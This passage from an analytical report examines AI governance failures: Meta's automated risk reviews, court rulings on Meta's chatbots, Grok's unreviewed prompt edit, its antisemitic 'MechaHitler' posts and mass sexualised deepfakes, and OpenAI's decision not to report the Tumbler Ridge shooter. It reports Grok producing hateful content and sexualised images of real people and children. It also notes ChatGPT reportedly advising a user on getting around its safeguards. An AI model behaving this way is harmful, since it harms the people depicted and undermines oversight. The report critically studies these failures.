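Meta was changing its wider review process at about the same time. Drawing on internal documents and on current and former employees, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR in May 2025, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that the firm planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and "integrity" reviews, the second of which includes violent content and falsehoods. A product change could not reach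 billions of users without their approval.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more advice, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. At Microsoft, which uses a similar questionnaire, people still make the decision.

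Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. NPR saw documents describing plans that may go further, since Meta was considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. The changes would affect the European Union less, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions for the EU.

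Several insiders objected to the plan. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the firm judged them partly on how fast they launched products. He had seen self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible" because the reviewers' job was to give a human view of what could go wrong.

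There is a good case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time, though she wanted them to keep a check on the software. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 product changes a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Reviewers who have to read all 1,000 are in a hurry and catch half of the dangerous ones, or 10. The firm then automates 900 reviews, which gives the reviewers ten times as long for each of the other 100, and they now catch 80% of the dangerous changes they see. The result depends on how many of those changes the product teams send them:

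- If the teams send 15 of the 20, the reviewers catch 12, which is better than before.
- If the teams send 10, the reviewers catch 8, which is worse.

This assumes that the software catches none of the rest, so it slightly underrates automation. But it shows why Krieger's objection is the important one. Reviewers can only use their extra time well if product teams recognise danger and are willing to report it, and those teams have the most to lose from a delay.

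Audits can reveal bad sorting only if they are large. In the better of the two examples, five dangerous changes remain among the 900 automated decisions. An auditor who checks 100 of the 900 at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one. Allyn and Bond do not report how many decisions Meta audits or what the audits have found.

Meta also told journalists that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Like Microsoft's count of sensitive-use reviews, this figure measures effort and is weak evidence of how many harms the reviews catch. Meta can't drop privacy reviews entirely, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required them since 2012.

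Automation suits verification much better than validation. If a questionnaire had asked in early 2025 whether a chatbot complied with the content standards, a team whose chatbot flirted with teenagers could have truthfully answered yes, and software that compares answers with rules would have found no violation. A human reviewer might have questioned the rule, but people had also approved the rulebook, so keeping people in the process is not enough. Sinha and Davis did object to romantic chatbots, and a firm that automates their kind of work needs another way to learn that a rule is wrong.

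### What the New Mexico court decided about chatbots

New Mexico won its case against Meta in two stages, but the result was not a verdict on the company's chatbots. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, which the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) describes as money to repair harm to young people's mental health.

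Both sums mainly concern social media. The state's summary of its claims lists misleading statements about safety, algorithms that led children toward predators and explicit material, weak age checks and addictive design, but doesn't mention chatbots. The jury counted young people who had used the platforms without proper information about the risks, and its count doesn't show how many of them had ever talked to a chatbot.

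The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) addresses chatbots separately. An expert on child exploitation had testified that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. Meta seemed surprised that people did not use its chatbots as instructed, although it had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers evade its age checks. The judge found this surprise unconvincing and ruled that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", so an impact assessment should have covered it.

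He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must do the same for adults who use a chatbot to simulate such a conversation with a minor. It therefore needs both a rule that bans these conversations and a product that follows the rule. Meta must report on its compliance every six months for five years. But the order protects only people in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the safeguards, PBS reported. Meta said it would appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

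Meta regularly publishes compliance reports on how common violations of its content rules are. In the social media part of the case, expert witness Nathaniel Lubin testified that the figures reflect what Meta can detect, and that teenagers can't learn from them how common problems such as sexual exploitation really are. The First Judicial District Court agreed that the reports do not adequately disclose the risks.

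The same problem could affect reports on chatbots. Suppose 10,000 conversations are harmful, the rules forbid 6,000 of them and the firm detects a third of those, so it reports 2,000 violations. If it loosens the rules to forbid only 3,000, it will report 1,000 violations, half as many, even though users had the same conversations. To guard against this, the court would need to see the rulebook as well as the count, or have somebody outside Meta grade a random sample of teenagers' chats.

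Other legal action in 2026 was also mostly about social media. In August, 29 state attorneys general took Meta to federal trial in California over harm to children and teenagers from its social media business, according to Fortune (2026) and ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026). According to court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. This is relevant to how Meta treats unwelcome research, but it is not evidence about what the chatbots did. Fortune also reported that New Mexico's attorney general was working with legislators on two bills to extend the state's protections to AI and chatbots.

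## Grok: changes released without effective review

Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In replies to X users who had not asked about it, Grok then began to bring up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of an organised extermination. Two more public failures followed. In July an update led Grok to post antisemitic remarks, and around the New Year users used it to make sexualised pictures from photographs of real people, including children. All three failures involved changes to a product already in public use.

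### The May 2025 edit

The edit to Grok's system prompt went live at about 3:15 AM Pacific time, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. It told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The firm had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had circumvented it. IT-Online reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

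xAI already knew about this weakness. In February Grok had briefly censored some sources, and xAI had blamed that on an unauthorised change too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a post, since deleted, that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, preserved the quotation.

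### How change control works

Change control is the set of rules and software that governs how an edit reaches a live product. Suppose an engineer wants to add the line "Keep replies short and funny" to a chatbot's system prompt. In a well-run firm, the edit goes through these steps:

1. The engineer, one of a few people with permission to propose edits, submits the old text, the new text and a reason. The system records all three.
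2. A colleague who did not write the edit approves it. If it could affect answers about politics, violence or children, a safety specialist must approve it too.
3. Software assembles the full prompt exactly as the model will receive it and reruns a fixed set of tests, including hostile conversations. A bad enough result blocks the release.
4. A small share of users gets the new version while staff watch the answers.
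5. If something goes wrong, the engineer on duty restores the previous version, which the firm has kept. This should take minutes and need no one's permission.

These rules are much stronger if the live system rejects any text without a recorded approval. Otherwise anyone with the right password can skip the review. Firms need a faster route for emergencies, but they can require two people to use it together and review the edit the next day.

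Even a one-line addition to a prompt can need careful review, though most such edits are harmless. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small after one of its updates made ChatGPT too flattering, and Grok's next failure came from a few lines of text.

### Old instructions return in July

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok account on X. The update accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

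To find the cause, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which removal stops the fault. It blamed three instructions: to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in a human and engaging way. The instruction to match tone is harmless in friendly threads but makes Grok add to the hatred in hateful ones.

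xAI could have run the same experiment before releasing the update, by replaying a few hundred hostile threads with and without it and comparing the answers. The company has not said whether it ran any such test.

The promises from May did little to prevent or shorten this failure:

- **Published prompts.** The line about political correctness appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published, Willison found. He had first blamed different lines, which were in the published version, so publication had pointed a careful reader to the wrong cause. xAI was copying its prompts to the public site by hand, and he urged it to automate this.
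- **Review of prompt edits.** By xAI's account, the prompt changed because of a code update. A rule that covers only employees who edit the prompt would not catch this, whereas a test of the fully assembled prompt would.
- **Round-the-clock monitoring.** xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8. Sixteen hours after 11 PM is 3 PM, so the update stayed live for at least three hours after that. In its first statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the firm referred to "being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it identify the problem quickly.

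xAI did publish the new prompt afterwards. By November its public collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But readers still had to trust that the published text was the text in use.

### Why one line can matter as much as retraining

A language model generates each word according to probabilities that depend on its parameters, the numbers learned in training, and on all the preceding text, starting with the system prompt. Editing the system prompt can therefore shift these probabilities in every conversation, as retraining can.

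In a simplified example, a model chooses between a decent reply and a hateful one. If the model's internal score for the decent reply is *d* points higher, the chance of the hateful reply is 1/(1 + *e*^*d*). The table shows how that chance changes when a new line in the prompt cuts the difference by four points.

| Model | Lead before | Chance of hateful reply | Lead after | Chance of hateful reply |
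|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safety training | 5 | 1 in 150 | 1 | 27% |
| Strong safety training | 12 | 1 in 160,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |

The same line ruins one product but leaves the other mostly usable, which helps with a dispute about the July posts. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame a prompt, because a prompt edit could not make other firms' models behave that way. xAI's ablations suggest that the instructions did trigger the posts, but Bicking may also be right that the model's safety training was weak. Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

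Retraining a large model takes a lot of time and many people, so someone is likely to question its purpose. A prompt edit can escape that scrutiny because one person can make it in a minute, even at 3:15 a.m., and it reaches every user at once.

Prompts can be changed quickly, which also makes them a tempting way to fix problems. xAI launched Grok 4 that same week without a model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests). The model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and when users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler jokes. xAI added lines to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and to distrust what websites said about it, and later had to extend one of those lines.

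### Image editing on X

The third failure developed over a longer period. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out the history. Grok could generate images from August 2024. From about April 2025, X users could ask the Grok account to edit an image, and the account posted the result publicly in the same thread. In July, xAI introduced a model that better preserved a person's face. On December 23–24, X gained a button for editing any image on the platform, including other people's.

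Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of women and children from ordinary photographs. At first, Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

The button may not have been the main cause. It sent users to Grok's separate website, while most complaints were about pictures posted by the Grok account, which had been able to edit images for months. People may have copied what they saw others doing, which was easy because the requests and results were public.

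Three organisations estimated the scale:

| Estimate by | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days around the New Year | Review of Grok's 4.4 million image posts | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit | 11 days from December 29 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, sorted with AI help | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |
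| AI Forensics, a nonprofit | December 25 to January 1 | Analysis of more than 20,000 images | Over half showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The first two results differ partly because The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted only women and described its estimate as conservative. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's sample count, 12,995 of 20,000. With a random sample that large, chance could shift the 3 million by about 30,000 either way. The figure for children rests on about 100 pictures, so chance alone could put it between roughly 18,000 and 28,000.

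Definitions affect these estimates more than chance does. The Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes some that are mild and probably some whose subjects did not mind. None of the three estimates shows how many pictures were illegal. Even if nine-tenths of the Center's total were harmless, 300,000 pictures would remain.

The companies' own figures are much less informative. By March 6, 2026, X had removed 126 posts as child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. xAI told the Canadian commissioner it had no reliable way to count such images on Grok's separate app and website.

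### What the companies had assessed

xAI had imagined this harm. In a privacy impact assessment of Grok, it wrote that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its safeguards, which included limits on how much people could do without logging in. It did not consider that a large number of users might do this at once.

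A risk rating that assumes occasional misuse can greatly underestimate the harm once a feature becomes popular. If 1,000 people a day try to make a prohibited image and the safeguards stop 95% of them, 50 succeed. If a trend raises attempts to a million, the same safeguards let through 50,000. A test that measures only the share of bad requests the model refuses would give the same score in both cases.

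xAI did not assess the Grok account on X separately. It argued that the account processed no new kind of data and only gave users another way to reach existing functions. That is true of the data but misses the main difference for the victim, since the account publishes its pictures to everyone who can see the thread. X Corp., the sister company that runs the platform, had assessed the image model from December 2024 and did not update its assessment to cover the July 2025 model until March 2026.

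X's reports to the European Union had a similar gap. The EU requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three reports X has published mentions Grok. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it.

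She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That number probably excludes X's moderators. Still, keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours. If the report is right, the safety team could not by itself have provided the monitoring that xAI promised in May.

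### Eleven days

X and xAI say they became aware of the problem on December 28. That day they began searching for violating posts, and the Grok account apologised for a picture of two young girls. The restrictions came later:

- **Early January.** X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).
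- **January 8.** xAI blocked the Grok account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people. Only paying X subscribers could still use the account to generate images.
- **January 14.** xAI extended the block to the Grok chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website. The app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people about a week later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.
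- **By June.** xAI had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and had stopped non-paying users from generating images in the main image section of its app and website.

The Center's sample begins on December 29, so all of its estimated 3 million images were made after the companies knew of the problem. Over the New Year, xAI could have stopped Grok from making any pictures of people while it worked on better filters, as Google did with Gemini, though this would also have blocked harmless edits. X Corp. nevertheless wrote in its updated assessment that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol.

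The January restrictions helped. By January 13–14, people in minimal clothing appeared in close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled, down from over half. X told the Canadian commissioner that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total. In June an investigation still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

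### The companies' case for fewer restrictions

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes. They said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes and that their policies forbid pornographic likenesses of people. They also said they had suspended offenders and reported some to the police.

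This is partly reasonable, since people misuse ordinary photo editors too, and too much caution also causes problems, as Gemini's refusals showed. Musk raised a similar worry about Grok's text in July 2025, when he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler.

The argument that users are responsible is weak for the Grok account, because xAI operates that account and published the pictures itself. A maker of photo-editing software doesn't post its customers' work under its own name. The firms also showed in January that they could block much of this material without withdrawing image editing altogether. The commissioner accepted that checking whether everyone in a picture has consented may be impractical, but concluded that this made safeguards before launch more important.

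### Regulators' findings

In June 2026, the Canadian privacy commissioner published findings that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law by failing to obtain valid consent and by using personal information for an inappropriate purpose. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the firms could show that their safeguards worked. The firms disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the tool, but agreed to quarterly reports, annual independent audits and regular monitoring. The commissioner has no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

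Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By October, it was deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom dropped age checks from the investigation after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified users see pornography, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

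The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened their own inquiries in February. The European Commission's case against X was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

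## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flagged user who was not reported to police

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Its staff discussed alerting the police, but the firm decided against it.

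Unlike xAI with Grok, OpenAI found the danger through its own monitoring, long before anyone was hurt. The dispute since then has been over the rule its staff applied and who made the final decision.

### From the flag to the ban

ChatGPT has too many conversations for people to read them all, so OpenAI uses software to look for signs of danger and has people read what it flags. In an August 2025 blog post, the firm said it sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to "a small team", which can ban accounts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the firm may tell the police.

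Van Rootselaar's account had gone through a process like this two months before the post. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the firm's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided to ban the account but not report her.

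She opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The firm discovered the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

A ban makes it harder for a dangerous user to get help from one chatbot but does little to stop the person. The firm may also lose sight of someone it had been able to watch, and the user learns that somebody noticed. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards.

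OpenAI's defence suggests that a monitoring team had plenty to notice. In a court filing on December 7, 2026, the firm said ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI offered these figures as evidence that its safeguards worked, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign, even if some had nothing to do with shootings. If many came from her second account, ChatGPT was refusing her requests while nobody at the firm knew she had returned.

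According to OpenAI, she also disliked its autumn 2025 updates, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90%. If she did move to a competitor, OpenAI could not have tracked her activity there, even with perfect monitoring.

### "Credible and imminent"

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26, OpenAI explained why it had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), the firm's vice president of global policy, wrote that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for doing so.

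A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they are likely to do so soon. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so a reviewer could have believed everything she wrote and still concluded, correctly, that no attack was imminent. The staff may have applied the rule properly, in which case the fault was in the rule, as it was with Meta's chatbot standards.

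Requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it to police makes sense if police can only respond to emergencies. It works badly when someone prepares for months, because it delays the report during the period when police, doctors and family have the most time to intervene.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. According to O'Leary, they now account for dangerous users who do not mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Yet its April 2026 policy still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the change seems to be mostly in how reviewers interpret those words.

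The claim that OpenAI would now report the account is hard to assess. A rule that catches one known case is easy to write after the event. Judging the new rule requires knowing how many other accounts it would have sent to the police in June 2025 and how many of those users were harmless, and the letter includes neither figure.

It does say that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, the firm could have applied the new criteria to cases it had recently decided not to report. There would have been few of these compared with all flagged accounts, and a case that a dozen employees had argued over should have been among the first reviewed. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

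### Who made the decision?

Seven families of people killed or injured sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The allegation goes further than The Wall Street Journal's first report, which said that some of about a dozen employees wanted to alert the police. Overruling the responsible team's formal recommendation would be more serious than settling a disagreement among colleagues.

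On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more suits. They also claimed that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, had overruled the investigators. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege this "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but do not know at first hand.

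Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who also denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. The denials Bond quotes don't show who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended reporting the user to police.

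British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on September 21, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the government cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The suit therefore does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

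Altman had already apologised in April in a letter to a local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the firm had not alerted the authorities, Fortune (2026) reported. The apology shows that OpenAI regrets the outcome, but not who decided against alerting the authorities or why.

The firm's messages from June 2025 would probably answer both questions, if a court makes them public. Until then, the best-supported account is that employees disagreed and at least some asked the firm to report the user to police, but more senior people with the power to do so refused.

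### Why most flagged users are harmless

Dangerous users are so rare that even very accurate software mostly flags harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The software flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of everyone else:

- 90% of 100 is 90 dangerous users.
- 0.1% of 99,999,900 is about 100,000 harmless users.

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is right, although the software is wrong about only one harmless user in a thousand.

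Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they pass on 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones, the firm reports 81 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones to the police, so about 7.5% of its reports are correct. The firm still misses 19 dangerous users, ten at the software stage and nine during human review.

Reviewers can also use a higher or lower threshold. The table adds an invented result for each alternative, with the software unchanged.

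| Reviewers' threshold | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Middle | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Low | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 27 more dangerous users and reports 900 more harmless people, or about 33 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only seven more and reports another 4,000 harmless people, or about 570 for each. The ratio rises because the higher thresholds already catch the dangerous users who are easiest to identify, and those who remain look much like everyone else.

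A report also doesn't guarantee that the police will prevent an attack. If they avert one attack for every ten dangerous people they hear about, the first move leads to about 330 reports of harmless people per attack averted, and the second to about 5,700. Many people would accept 330 police enquiries to stop a school shooting but hesitate at 5,700.

Whether a firm should lower its threshold depends a great deal on where the threshold is now. OpenAI's rule in June 2025 seems to be the high threshold in the table. If so, lowering it somewhat would be worthwhile, but outsiders can't confirm this without the firm's own figures for the table.

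### What the police already knew

British Columbia says in its suit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. There is reason to doubt this, because local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, and the attack still happened.

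But the same history makes the lack of a report more serious, because OpenAI knew what she had written and the police knew about the guns, but neither had both pieces of information.

The earlier example shows how a report that looks weak to the firm can become strong evidence when police combine it with their own records. Suppose police receive the 81 dangerous and 1,000 harmless names and check each one. Half of the dangerous people have a history of police visits and access to guns, compared with 1% of the harmless ones. Narrowing the list to people with both leaves about 40 dangerous people and ten harmless ones, so four in five are dangerous.

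This is probably the best argument for setting the reporting threshold lower than the firm's own certainty would justify. It depends on the police checking their records before visiting anyone, and not keeping the other 1,000 names on file. It also leaves out the 41 dangerous people with no record.

### Can the reviewers keep up?

Reviewing the 100,000 flags in the example at ten minutes each would take almost 17,000 hours, a year's work for about ten people. In a year, a team of three would have three minutes for each flag, which isn't long enough to read several days of someone's conversations.

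OpenAI called its team small in August 2025. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the team's size. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

A dozen people discussed the account, so a lack of staff doesn't explain the June 2025 decision, though it might help explain why nobody noticed the second account. It also limits what OpenAI can gain from another promise in the letter, to periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses for violence. If the firm in the example made its software more sensitive, it might flag 95 dangerous users instead of 90, but also 300,000 harmless users instead of 100,000. Without new hires, reviewers would have a third of the time for each case. If the hurry cut the share of flagged dangerous users they recognise from 90%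 to 80%, they would report 76 dangerous users, down from 81.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. The firm disclosed the figure on October 30 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the figure has no baseline. OpenAI didn't give the total for any earlier quarter or the number of users and conversations behind the figure. Nor did it say which countries were involved, how many cases concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. If the referrals were as accurate as those in the example, about 15 of 200 would concern dangerous people at the middle threshold and about 70 at the high threshold. A rise in the next figure could mean that OpenAI had found more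 dangerous users, lowered its threshold, or gained customers.

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about disrupted plots. One, from Florida, was about a cyberstalking case. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. It is unclear whether he was about to commit a terrible crime or was harmless, like the 1,000 people in the example. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, OpenAI could easily correct this by including the replies, which can change how a message reads.

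OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country. The reports would be most useful if they gave the number of accounts at each stage (flagged, read, banned and reported) and what the police found. OpenAI could also ask outside experts to reread a random sample of the cases it chose not to report, because another case like Tumbler Ridge would be among those.

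### The argument for a high threshold

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. The newspaper noted that people tell chatbots their most intimate thoughts.

Someone with unwanted violent thoughts, a victim imagining revenge on an abuser and a crime novelist could all write things that look alarming out of context. If they expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it, including people it might have persuaded to see a doctor. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can itself cause harm. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police may be more dangerous than the person OpenAI reports.

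These are good reasons for caution, and they are strongest for the low threshold, where more than 98% of the people reported are harmless. They are less persuasive as a defence of the decision about Van Rootselaar. By then software had scanned her conversations and about a dozen employees had discussed them, so she had already lost much of her privacy. Similarly, in the example, OpenAI's staff would read the conversations of 100,000 harmless users whatever threshold they used for calling the police. Someone who objects mainly to strangers reading private conversations should object to the monitoring, which a high reporting threshold does not reduce.

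OpenAI also has options besides banning a user or calling the police. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. In December it added warnings within the chat and temporary account pauses. These measures do little harm to a novelist flagged by mistake, so the firm can use them at a much lower threshold. They might calm an angry user but seem unlikely to stop someone determined to commit violence.

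### A legal duty to warn

The courts may decide whether OpenAI was legally required to alert the police. In its filing of December 7, OpenAI asked for the lawsuits to be dismissed, arguing that it has no such duty. It said it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person".

In California, where the cases are being fought, the psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 ruling by the state's supreme court. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist told campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and that telling the police had not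 been enough.

OpenAI reasonably argues that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist meets a few dozen patients and is trained to judge them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and sees only what they type. But OpenAI keeps a written record of every threat and employs people to decide which ones are serious, so it can't easily argue that making those decisions is impossible.

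Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that AI firms should have to report violent threats. He objects that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product. Reporting a user invites awkward questions about what the firm's chatbot said to that person, and a firm can usually avoid them by staying silent. A legal duty to report would change that incentive. There is a precedent in child exploitation material, which the law already required OpenAI's investigators to look for, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

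A duty to report as narrow as the therapist's might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because no public account of the June 2025 conversations says that Van Rootselaar named a victim. A broad duty to report anything alarming could easily do harm. If a firm has to pay for every attacker it fails to report, and pays nothing for reporting harmless people, its safest policy is to report almost everyone its reviewers have doubts about. In the example, that means using the low threshold, which would lead the firm to report an additional seven dangerous people and 4,000 harmless ones compared with the middle threshold. A sensible law would have to set the threshold itself and penalise careless reports as well as failures to report.

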